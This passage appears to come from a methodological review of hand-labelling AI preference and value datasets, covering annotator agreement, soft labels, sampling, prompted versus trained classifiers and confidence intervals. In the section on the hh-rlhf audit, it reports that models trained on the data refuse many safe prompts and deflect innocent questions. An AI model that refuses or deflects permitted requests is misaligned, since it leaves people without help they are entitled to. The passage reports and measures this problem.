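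The tasks differed, however. Annotators could often identify a conversation's dominant value from the first line, because it usually follows from the user's request. The audit's annotators had to judge the assistant's reply, including whether an awkward answer was a refusal, a failure or an insult. *Value Imprint*'s annotators had also practised and discussed the codebook at length before their check, while Chehbouni and colleagues report no comparable training. Discussion can make a codebook clearer, but it can also teach a group habits that the codebook doesn't contain. A newcomer with only the written rules would then agree less often. Obi and colleagues did not test this with new annotators.

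They also measured agreement before the main round of labelling, so their score doesn't show how consistent the annotators were during that round. A random sample of 200 records would include only about six labelled Justice and about a dozen each labelled Empathy and Well-being, so the overall alpha could be high even if the annotators disagreed about most of these. Unreliable labels may therefore partly explain the classifier's poor scores on Empathy and Well-being.

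The same set of labels can look more or less reliable depending on how agreement is measured. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), five co-authors answered a fixed list of questions about 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Two of the five read each paper. The table shows their agreement on four of the questions.

| Question | Raw agreement | Mean kappa | Alpha |
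|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper treat values as measurable? | 88.8% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Which people's values does it mean? | 86.8% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| How large was its pool of raters? | 63.7% | 0.06 | 0.35 |

By kappa, the annotators were most consistent on the first question and close to chance on the last, but alpha is higher for the last question than for the first. The two measures differ partly because the kappas are averages over four pairs of annotators, while alpha uses all the annotators at once. Lopsided answers also contribute, because when nearly every paper gets the same answer, a few disagreements can bring the score close to zero. On another measure in the same paper, which fixes chance agreement at 50%, the first question scores 0.78.

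A score is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement, the category shares and a description of how the annotators prepared. James also recommends a confidence interval, which neither *Value Imprint* nor the audit provides. For a kappa of 0.50 on 400 items, the interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.57.

### When a classifier agrees with its labels more than people agree with each other

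Averaging the audit's three accuracies by the size of each category gives the classifier's overall match with its test labels:

0.118 × 52% + 0.445 × 79% + 0.437 × 81% = 77%.

This assumes that a category's accuracy is the share of its hand-labelled conversations that the classifier labelled correctly. The result is about seven points above the agreement between the two sets of human labels. The classifier's kappa would be about 0.61 if it used the three categories as often as the annotators did. Chehbouni and colleagues found that it used them in similar proportions on the full dataset.

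A result like this should be impossible if human agreement limits how well a classifier can do. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is that agreement between annotators is approximately such a limit. Some of its results fit, such as those on Albanian and Spanish tweets, where the annotators agreed little and the classifiers did barely better than chance. But James, citing later work, advises against treating agreement as a hard ceiling, and simple arithmetic supports this.

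Suppose every conversation has one label on which careful readers would eventually settle, and each annotator picks it 82.5% of the time and otherwise chooses one of the other two at random. Two annotators then agree on 0.825² + 2 × 0.0875² = 70% of conversations, as in the audit. A perfect classifier would match a single annotator more often, 82.5% of the time, because only the annotator would make errors. On these assumptions, a classifier that matches 77% of the labels would give the settled label for about 92% of conversations, which is more often than either annotator does.

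A classifier can also exceed human agreement by learning the habits of the people who labelled its training data, including their mistakes. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), models that classified recordings of brain activity exceeded the usual agreement between experts on a collection labelled by a single team. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to replicate one rater's or one team's judgement. On a second collection, labelled differently, the models only approached the top of the 82–88% range for human agreement.

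In the audit, the same few authors labelled both the training and the test conversations, so either explanation could hold. Scoring the classifier against the second set of labels would help to show which is right, provided that those conversations had stayed out of training. The classifier should match both sets about equally well if it had learned the settled labels, but do noticeably worse on the second if it had learned the first annotators' habits. In *Value Imprint*, as is usual, the classifier matched its test labels less often (80%) than the annotators agreed with each other (89%, as implied by their alpha).

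### Slips, vague categories and differences of view

Annotators disagree for several reasons, which call for different remedies. An annotator may misread a conversation or click the wrong button. The codebook may be unclear about a case, so that two careful readers apply it differently. Or two annotators may both understand the category but have different opinions about what belongs in it.

Chehbouni and colleagues give two examples of annotators disagreeing, and neither looks like a careless error. In one, a user asks for the "gayest" thing the assistant has ever seen. The assistant restates the word as a stereotype and then says it doesn't understand the question. One annotator labelled the reply harmful and the other unhelpful, and both labels fit. A rule about which category takes priority would resolve this. In the other example, the assistant says it doesn't quite support the Black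 Lives Matter movement because it would prefer a less confrontational approach. One annotator found this harmful and the other acceptable. A more detailed codebook could make them agree, but it would have to adopt one annotator's view.

The people who choose between responses also disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two preference datasets that included every annotator's individual judgement. Leaving aside slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. These scores are low for labels that developers often treat as ground truth.

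The team then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people had disagreed. They allowed several causes per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

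Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their method may overstate the share that do, because almost any two responses differ in length or format, and a reader who looks afterwards for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one, even if an annotator clicked at random. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

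*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that an annotator may have no preference at all. It describes a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers people give only because the task requires them. Answers of this last kind can differ even when the annotators have the same values.

Asking the same person twice helps to tell these cases apart, because slips and invented preferences lower self-agreement. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels more than with each other's in all but one dataset. When people repeat their own answers but contradict one another, the cause is more likely to be an unclear category or a real difference of view. Researchers can then rewrite the rule and have new annotators apply it. If the disagreement shrinks, the rule was probably vague, but if it persists, people may hold different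 views.

### One agreed label or several?

Most classifiers train on one label per item, so a team with several labels per item has to combine them or find another way to use them. The simplest method is majority voting. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed estimating how reliable each annotator is and giving the reliable ones more influence. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites evidence that such models can beat majority voting and get good data from non-experts. These models assume that each item has a single correct label, which is reasonable when annotators make slips but much less so when they hold different views. *Judging with Confidence* instead trains a model to predict the whole spread of human judgements.

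Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winning response hides other legitimate answers. For example, a person might give the year of Malaysia's independence as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three of them judged each prompt, and they could accept as many responses as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people.

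That figure needs its own correction for chance. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response accepted by a majority. The result shows that people often find several answers good enough, which is a fair objection to forcing a choice, but it does not show that the discarded answers represent distinct cultural viewpoints. Evidence for that has to come from the reasons participants wrote down, and Chua and colleagues give examples in which those reasons reflect coherent local or practical concerns.

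One way to keep the disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record the proportion of votes. If three of four annotators prefer response A, its soft label is 0.75. The loss for a reward model then becomes

−0.75 × log p − 0.25 × log(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that A wins. The loss is lowest at p = 0.75, which corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points in the reward model's score. Majority voting turns the label into 1, and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the model learns to be as confident about a split vote as about a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from four public datasets and compares them with majority votes. It also tests a model that predicts a spread for each response as well as an average score.

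Reward models trained on aggregated ratings lose information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and still scored them 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. A model they trained to predict a distribution of scores was better at recognising disputed pairs.

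The argument for one agreed label is that contradictory labels can teach a model the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues, who assembled Skywork-Reward-V2, mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, and their reward models tended to pick up superficial cues such as text format. Clear annotation protocols improved performance. A single label also suits content categories with a firm definition. If the codebook says that a reply which only repeats the query is unhelpful, an annotator who calls it acceptable has made an error that isn't worth preserving.

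*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes labels that contradict each other logically but keeps labels that differ only in degree. For example, two annotators might prefer the same response, but one rates the rejected response "normal" and the other rates it "bad". The model learns a range of plausible ratings from such cases.

A sensible compromise is to collect repeat labels for the test set first. Training can tolerate some random labelling errors because they partly average out over thousands of examples, but errors in the test labels make the only measurement of the classifier less reliable. Under the assumptions used earlier, one annotator gives the settled label 82.5% of the time, and a majority of three does so about 92% of the time. If the three annotators still disagree after a second look, the disagreement is worth reporting as a result.

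### Do the categories measure what they name?

Annotators can agree perfectly on a category that measures the wrong thing. As James notes, high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and it confirms only that people apply them consistently. For labels meant to identify human values, the problem starts with how "value" is defined.

Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the 94 papers they reviewed neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. 82% of the papers used preferences as a stand-in for values. Smart and colleagues object that this reduces complex ideas, which depend on culture and situation, to a choice between two options.

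Smart and colleagues' percentages also come from hand labels, so they need the same scrutiny. Raw agreement on whether a paper defines value was 75%, with a kappa of 0.22, so the 79% figure could change noticeably with different readers. The text puts average agreement at around 85%, but the figures in the results table average 70%. Smart and colleagues also say that 29 papers gave the size of their rater pool and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. Both can be true only if about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than they read. The question about pool size also had the second-lowest kappa. Their broad point, that authors in this field rarely define values, holds even with a large margin of error.

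*Value Imprint* does define its categories, so readers can question them. Obi and colleagues identify Information Seeking by a specific request, a need for accuracy, some urgency, and an expectation that the assistant will act as a reliable store of information. These signs describe a type of request. Smart and colleagues cite the anthropologist David Graeber, who defines values in the sociological sense as ideas about what is ultimately good, proper or desirable in life. Someone looking for a flu vaccination may value health, family or duty to others, but the category records none of this. By Graeber's definition, the finding that information values dominate hh-rlhf partly restates the fact that people ask assistants questions.

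The audit's categories are closer to what an annotator can observe, but some responses fit none of them. "Acceptable" requires a refusal or an explanation of harm, so it excludes a correct answer to an innocent prompt, such as the one about dinosaurs, even though that answer is neither a failure nor harmful. "Unhelpful" is too broad, because it covers both gibberish and a request for more information, which can be the best reply to an unclear question. How annotators handled such cases directly affects the 11.8% and 44.5% figures.

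Evidence from outside the labels can show whether a category captures something real. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on hh-rlhf, first by fine-tuning them on the chosen responses and then with DPO. If nearly half of the chosen harmless responses fail to answer, the models should learn to fail in the same way, and they did. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% when it was trained on only the helpful portion. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset responded that it didn't understand the question.

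The same experiment used a measure that merged categories the annotators had separated. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which occur both when a model declines on principle and when it fails to understand. The audit defines replies that decline on principle as acceptable and replies that fail to understand as unhelpful, so the 61% is not a count of acceptable refusals.

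## How many hand labels are needed, and can a large language model replace them?

The two audits described so far used about 4,200 and 6,501 hand labels. Whether that is enough depends more on how many examples each category has and how clearly the codebook separates the categories than on the totals. Instead of training a classifier, researchers can also describe the categories in a prompt and ask a large language model for the labels.

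### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a classifier's score changes with the number of hand labels it trains on. To draw one, researchers train the classifier on 250 examples, then on 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and score each version on the same held-out test set. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. If the last doubling of the training set added only half a point, another thousand labels will probably add little. Each size needs several runs with different examples, because fine-tuning on few examples is unstable and a score can rise because of the particular examples drawn rather than the number of labels.

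*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses these curves to find how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform a model that works from instructions alone. The idea comes from Scao and Rush, who in 2021 measured the value of a prompt in labelled examples. If a prompted model reaches an F1 of 0.75 without any examples, and a trained classifier needs 600 labels to match it, the prompt is worth 600 labels. A team that can hand-label more than 600 examples will then get better labels from the classifier.

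Published studies differ widely in how many labels are needed before adding more stops helping much. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) covers models that learn from pairs of texts to score how strongly a text expresses something, such as fear of immigration. After training on 500 labelled pairs, the encoder model DeBERTa-v3-large beat the best prompted model at measuring grandstanding, but it needed more data for its scores to be as accurate in absolute terms. With 2,000 pairs, it matched or beat almost every method of prompting a model to score one text at a time.

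The benefit of adding examples to a prompt levels off much sooner. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports a plateau at about 25 to 50 examples. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026), which is about finding names and other entities in text, the gains became marginal after 75 to 100 examples. This is plausible because the prompted model can already apply the category roughly, and the examples only have to clarify its boundaries.

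### The rarest category sets the total

Studies of intent detection, in which a program works out what a customer wants, often report the number of labelled examples per category. Ten examples for each of the 150 intents in the CLINC150 benchmark make 1,500 labels. The same number of labels, spread evenly over the hh-rlhf audit's three categories, would give a classifier 500 examples of each, fifty times as many.

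A random sample rarely contains equal numbers of each category. If a category makes up a share s of the dataset, n random labels contain n × s examples of it on average. Getting an average of 100 examples of a category with a 3% share therefore takes 100 / 0.03 = 3,333 labels, and about half of samples that size will contain fewer than 100. A 95% chance of getting at least 100 requires about 3,900 labels. For a category with a 1% share, an average of 100 examples requires 10,000 labels.

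Labelling more records at random is an inefficient way to improve a classifier on a rare category. To double their 203 examples of Justice, Obi and colleagues would have to label another 6,501 records. About 4,400 of these would be Information Seeking or Wisdom/Knowledge, which the classifier already labels fairly well.

### Random, stratified and active sampling

Stratified sampling divides the data into groups and draws a chosen number of texts from each. Nobody knows a text's category before labelling it, so researchers group the texts by something a program can compute, such as keywords or the output of a rough first classifier.

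Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 texts concern justice. A keyword filter flags 5,000 texts, 2,000 of them correctly. Labelling 250 flagged texts should yield about 100 justice examples, while random sampling would take about 3,333 labels to find as many. But the filter misses 1,000 justice texts that use other words. A classifier trained only on flagged texts would learn the obvious cases and might miss the same 1,000, so the team should label some unflagged texts too. A random sample of 250 unflagged texts would contain two or three about justice.

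Together, these 500 texts would make a reasonable training set but a misleading test set, because about a fifth of them concern justice, compared with 3% of the dataset. A classifier that finds 80% of justice texts and wrongly flags 2% of the others has a precision of 91% if justice texts make up 20% of the total, but only 55% if they make up 3%. Weighting can correct for this by counting each flagged text in the sample as 20 texts in the dataset and each unflagged one as 380. The correction is fragile, though, because one labelling mistake among the unflagged texts changes the estimated number of justice texts by 380.

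Active sampling uses a model to decide what people should label next. In the most common version, the team trains a first classifier, labels the texts that classifier is least sure about and trains again, so that fewer labels go to easy cases. Movva, Milli and colleagues tested a related method on Community Alignment in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). To learn whether individual annotators preferred paragraphs or lists, they chose the pairs whose responses differed most in this respect. With only a few conversations per annotator, these pairs improved predictions more than randomly chosen ones did.

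Active sampling is the worst of the three methods for choosing a test set. The set would consist of texts that one classifier found difficult, so that classifier's score would be too low and comparisons with other classifiers would be unfair. Weighting the texts can correct this only if the team recorded each text's chance of selection, and even then, texts that had no chance of selection remain unrepresented.

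It is therefore best to draw the test set at random first and set it aside. The team can then choose training examples by any method that finds useful ones. If the random test set contains too few examples of a rare category, the team can add a stratified sample with known weights.

### Are rare categories learned worst?

Obi and colleagues attribute their weak results on Empathy and Well-being to a scarcity of examples. This explanation fits six of their seven values, whose order by number of examples is almost the same as their order by F1 (the rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The exception is Justice, which has the fewest examples but the highest F1. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.21.

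The sizes of the differences are also hard to explain by a shortage of examples. Civility has about a fifth as many examples as Information Seeking (495 against 2,403), but its F1 is only 0.02 lower. Empathy has four fifths as many as Civility (396 against 495), but its F1 is 0.18 lower than Civility's. If the number of examples explained these scores, F1 would barely change between 2,403 and 495 examples and then drop sharply between 495 and 396, which is unlikely.

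Overlapping definitions are a better explanation. The codebook defines Empathy partly by situations that call for emotional support, and Well-being by people thriving physically, mentally, emotionally and spiritually. A request for help with anxiety fits both. Similarly, the "acceptable" category in the hh-rlhf audit had about 500 hand-labelled conversations, as many as Civility, yet the classifier got only 52% of them right. The annotators also had trouble applying the audit's categories.

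Two easy checks can help tell the explanations apart. One is to retrain the classifier with half of the Empathy examples. If its F1 hardly changes, collecting more is unlikely to help. The other is to see which labels the missed Empathy records received. If most were labelled Well-being, the team needs a clearer rule or a merged category.

Rarity can still be a problem. About 160 training examples were enough for Justice, probably because of its distinctive vocabulary, but 16 might not have been.

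### Trained encoder or prompted model?

In 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues tried Llama 3 70B as a labeller for their hh-rlhf audit and rejected its labels. That model is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models. Results from more recent comparisons are mixed and depend heavily on the task.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) compares fine-tuned encoders with zero-shot language models, which get instructions but no examples. The language models recognised sentiment as well as an encoder trained on a large hand-labelled dataset, and sometimes significantly better. But the encoders beat most of the language models at identifying topics and genres. According to the paper, this is because topic and genre labels follow specific guidelines, which a model can learn from examples but not from general knowledge.

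*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) casts doubt on this rule, which would be convenient for preference datasets because most of their codebooks are custom-made. The study took the tasks from 24 published language-processing papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a model built for decisions such as classification. Without examples, Jev matched the original method on some test sets whose definitions cite annotation guidelines, and fell short on many whose definitions do not. The description of a task was therefore a poor guide to which method would do better. The number of possible labels was a more useful guide, since Jev did worse on all five test sets with more than 300.

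Prompted models find some categories hard to recognise even when there are few categories to choose from. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines how Reddit users respond to misinformation. Fine-tuned encoders outperformed every zero-shot model tested, mainly because they were better at recognising users who believed the false claim, but the fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached a macro F1 of only 0.62.

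The choice of language model also matters. In *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, the average F1 was 0.28 for a Gemma model with 270 million weights, 0.36 for one with a billion, and 0.66 for Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion. A poor result from a small model is therefore weak evidence against prompting in general. Language models did best on topics and somewhat less well on intent and emotion, which are closer to the categories in a codebook of values.

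A prompted model does not remove the need for hand labels, because someone has to check how often it is wrong. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) discusses studies that use a hand-labelled sample to correct estimates based on automatic labels. The less accurate the automatic labels are, the more hand labels the correction needs. The average prompted model needed hand labels for 18.8% of the texts to match the precision a fine-tuned RoBERTa achieved with 10%.

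### What the labels cost

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude models. The prompted models were more accurate on one benchmark (96.1–96.5% versus 92.7–94.8%). On another, the encoders reached 93.6–94.5% and the prompted models 87.0–94.5%. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries by subject, no prompted model beat the best encoder. Classifying a million DBPedia texts cost $7 to $11 with an encoder and $463 to $2,702 with a prompted model.

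These prices exclude the hand labels used to train the encoder. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper (Liu et al.) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each human-labelled pair. Content labels may cost more or less, but at those rates 5,000 training labels would cost $500 to $3,500. Using the encoder would save that much only after it had labelled somewhere between 190,000 and 7.7 million texts. With 338,704 texts, hh-rlhf is near the bottom of this range. Labelling them once with a prompted model would cost about $160 to $900 at the DBPedia rates, and somewhat more in practice because the conversations are longer.

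Prompting can also be much cheaper than this. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes the waste to sending the model one text at a time instead of several per prompt. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), the open model DeepSeek-V3 labelled 1,000 texts in 71 minutes for less than three cents. At that rate, hh-rlhf would take about 17 days unless the team ran many requests in parallel. For a single pass over a dataset of this size, accuracy is usually a better reason than money for choosing one method over the other. An encoder has a clearer cost advantage when a team labels tens of millions of texts or keeps labelling new ones.

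The two methods can also be combined. In the study of names and entities, people labelled up to 300 examples for the prompt, a language model used them to label 2,000 texts, and a BERT-based model was then trained on those texts. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, small models do most of the labelling, directed by a large one. With DeepSeek-V3, this cut the cost by 70% and the time by 63%.

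### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series of reward models, applies this combination to preference labels. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and the quality of the recorded preferences was uncertain. People labelled a small part (the gold data), and language models labelled a larger part (the silver data) using the gold data as a guide. Reward models then did most of the sorting of the remaining pairs.

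Before anyone judged the preferences in this first, human-guided stage, language models described each pair. They gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. People checked the first three, the content labels, on 500 items and accepted 96% of the task types, 91% of the controversy ratings and 87% of the objectivity ratings.

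Human annotators used these descriptions to judge which response was better. They could also consult search engines and language models, and had to search for factual questions, but they made the final decision themselves. They skipped pairs when they could not tell which response was better, so the gold data contains fewer close calls than the original datasets.

The first stage consisted of eight rounds with three steps each:

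1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, a program looked for similar pairs that still needed checking. If the reward model had picked the wrong response, the program retrieved eight. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right response. A correct answer at 60% brought in four new pairs, and one at 90% brought in only one.
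3. Language models labelled the new pairs. Each prompt contained up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, and the program combined the answers first within each model and then across models.

The second step is a form of active sampling, because it adds labels where the reward model is weakest. It also makes the gold pairs influence the training data, so accuracy on them is no longer an independent test. Results on seven outside benchmarks are stronger evidence.

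This stage produced roughly a million pairs. Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and the number of new human labels may be closer to 100,000. Fewer than twenty annotators together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months.

The second stage involved no human labelling. If the best reward model gave the recorded winner a probability above 50%, the pair kept its label. Otherwise, language models judged it again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs, as a cross-check. About five million pairs passed because their original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model or the language models.

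The team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. The largest model trained on the 26 million had eight billion weights and averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion weights. Many of the discarded pairs were useful with the preference reversed, and adding these raised the average to 88.6.

People also checked samples of the second stage's decisions. They agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of those to reverse one. When two older reward models made these decisions instead, people agreed with only 69–72% of those to keep a label and 57–61% of those to reverse one. The human labels therefore improved decisions about pairs that no person had read.

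### How much did the human labels contribute?

Liu and colleagues tested parts of the procedure separately, using only the first round because a full run takes months. They trained a reward model on each version of the data and compared average benchmark scores:

| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Language models filter the pairs without human examples | +0.1 |
| People curate the pairs | +2.3 |
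| Similar gold examples go into the language models' prompt | +0.9 |

The first two effects are relative to a model trained on the starting data, and the third is relative to language-model labelling without the gold examples. A second experiment compared three ways of working for the human annotators, again relative to the starting model:

| What the annotators had | Effect in points |
|---|---|
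| Only the conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also the descriptions from the language models | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | +3.2 |

The same annotators worked in all three ways, each time on a different subset of pairs so that they couldn't rely on memory. Reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance, and people who saw only the pair may have been no better than the language models, which gained 0.1. Most of the improvement came when people had guidelines and could check facts, partly with the help of language models. The "human curation" in these results was therefore done by people and language models together, and simply hiring annotators to pick the better response might achieve much less.

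Language models alone agreed with 75% of the gold labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without language-model tools agreed with 81% and 76%. Language models combined with human curation and retrieved gold examples reached 93% and 84%, but the combined method has an advantage because it draws on the same gold data used to score it.

Repeating the process without people produced a lower score than using human guidance. After eight rounds of filtering by language models and the best reward model, the score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 83.0 when the reversed pairs were also included.

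The gain of 0.1 is still a poor predictor of the gain from newer models. The early labellers included GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Liu and colleagues mention weak judges as a possible cause of the small gain. They later tested an ensemble of all the project's language models, including more recent ones, directly as judges. It averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the reward model with eight billion weights. The ensemble was too expensive to run on millions of pairs, which is one reason to train a smaller model even when a prompted one is equally accurate.

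### Finding features without hand-labelled categories

Every method so far starts with categories that people wrote, but Movva and colleagues find the categories automatically. They convert each response in a pair into a vector, leaving out the prompt, and subtract one vector from the other to represent how the responses differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of that feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

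Applied to hh-rlhf, the method showed that responses which express uncertainty or deflect the question win 14 percentage points less often. A team with a fixed codebook might not have looked for deflection. Responses that engage with violent or illegal requests also win 14 points less often, while those that give direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question win 7 points more often. In votes from Chatbot Arena, responses that refuse a request win 31 points less often.

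The descriptions are less certain than the features. To check each description, another language model judged which response fitted it better in each of 300 pairs. The correlation between these judgements and the feature's activity averaged 0.33 over seven datasets, and about 20 of the 32 features passed a significance test; the researchers discarded the rest. A description that passes can still be too broad or miss part of what activates the feature.

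There is some human evidence for the method. Annotators had explained their preferences in writing for 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the four active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. This suggests the active features were informative, although the standard for a match was lenient. Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the most predictive features as understandable and 41 as helpful, but they were rating the descriptions, not how well the descriptions fit the pairs.

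In *SEAL* (2025), Revel and colleagues listed features such as helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and breaches of privacy, and had GPT-4 Turbo directly label 19 of them in the 321,600 chosen and rejected texts of hh-rlhf's training set. They asked mainly yes-or-no questions because its ratings from 1 to 3 had been inconsistent. They then used the labels to study what a reward model had learned. After training on hh-rlhf, the reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than comparable harmful ones, whereas an earlier version without this training had scored them 0.85 points lower.

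The trained reward model still disagreed with the recorded human preference in 26% of pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels often disagreed with it on the same pairs. The labels matched the human preference in 86% of pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but in only 34% of pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign of noise in the dataset, but two language models can also make the same mistakes about what people want.

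Revel and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo's labels by having two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of the data. They found strong agreement on harmlessness and somewhat less on helpfulness, but the labels for sentiment and eloquence were in some cases entirely uncorrelated. They stress that GPT-4 Turbo's labels are not a ground truth, so the comparison can't show which model was right.

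Both methods therefore need hand labels for checking, though not for training. For the sparse autoencoder, people should judge whether each feature's description fits, using pairs where the feature is active and pairs where it is not. A hundred pairs for each of 20 features would take 2,000 judgements, nearly half as many as the hh-rlhf audit needed for its whole hand-labelled set. For *SEAL*, annotators could answer all 19 questions about the same random texts without seeing GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Three hundred texts would give a fair estimate of accuracy for common features such as helpfulness. A feature found in 1% of texts would appear in about three of them, so checking it would require a stratified sample or thousands more labels.

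## How is the classifier's accuracy measured, and how precise is the figure?

Researchers judge labels from both trained encoders and prompted models by comparing a sample with hand labels. They usually report a single score, such as the 80% accuracy in *Value Imprint*. That figure doesn't show the large differences between categories, and the scores for rare categories have wide margins of error.

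### Averaging over unequal categories

Information Seeking makes up 37% of the hand-labelled set in *Value Imprint*, so a program that gave every record that label would be 37% accurate. This is the baseline for the trained classifier's 80% accuracy.

F1 shows more clearly than accuracy how little a program does if it labels every example Information Seeking. Its F1 for that value is 0.54, from 100% recall and 37% precision, and its F1 for each of the other six values is zero.

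| | Always "Information Seeking" | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37% | 80% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Macro (unweighted) F1 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Obi and colleagues publish RoBERTa's F1 score for each of the seven values. The weighted average of these scores is 0.3696 × 0.831 + 0.3075 × 0.815 + … + 0.0312 × 0.883 = 0.80, and the unweighted average is 5.428 / 7 = 0.78.

Weighted and macro F1 are close here partly because Justice, the rarest value, has the highest score. If the classifier stopped recognising Justice altogether, so that its F1 for that value was zero, weighted F1 would fall only to 0.77, but macro F1 would fall to 0.65. A study that makes claims about rare values should therefore report macro F1. However, macro F1 is less stable, because the about 41 Justice records in the test set count as much as the about 480 Information Seeking records.

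### Confidence intervals for small test sets

Obi and colleagues don't report the classifier's recall for Justice. Suppose it found 36 of the 41 Justice records in the test set, a recall of 88%, which is close to its F1. A different 41 records would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall.

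The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For an observed share p among n items, with z = 1.96,

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n),

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

For 36 out of 41, the Wilson interval is centred on 84.6% with a half-width of 10.1 points, so it runs from 74% to 95%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the proportion is near 0% or 100%. If the classifier had found all 41 records, that formula would give 100% with no margin of error, whereas Wilson's would give 91% to 100%.

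The table applies the formula to both audits. For the hh-rlhf audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, the counts are estimates from the category shares.

| Score | Correct / total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Value Imprint*, all values | 1,040 / 1,300 | 78–82% |
| *Value Imprint*, Justice (supposed recall) | 36 / 41 | 74–95% |
| hh-rlhf audit, harmful | 149 / 184 | 75–86% |
| hh-rlhf audit, unhelpful | 148 / 187 | 73–84% |
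| hh-rlhf audit, acceptable | 26 / 50 | 39–65% |

The audit measured 52% accuracy on acceptable conversations, but the classifier could plausibly miss anywhere from about a third to about three fifths of them. The two-point difference in accuracy between harmful and unhelpful conversations is too small to show that the classifier is better at one than the other.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many test records. To measure a recall of 80% to within five points, a team needs about 250 test records of that category. The Justice category makes up only 3% of records, so a random test set would have to contain about 7,900 records to include that many, which is more than the Purdue team labelled in total.

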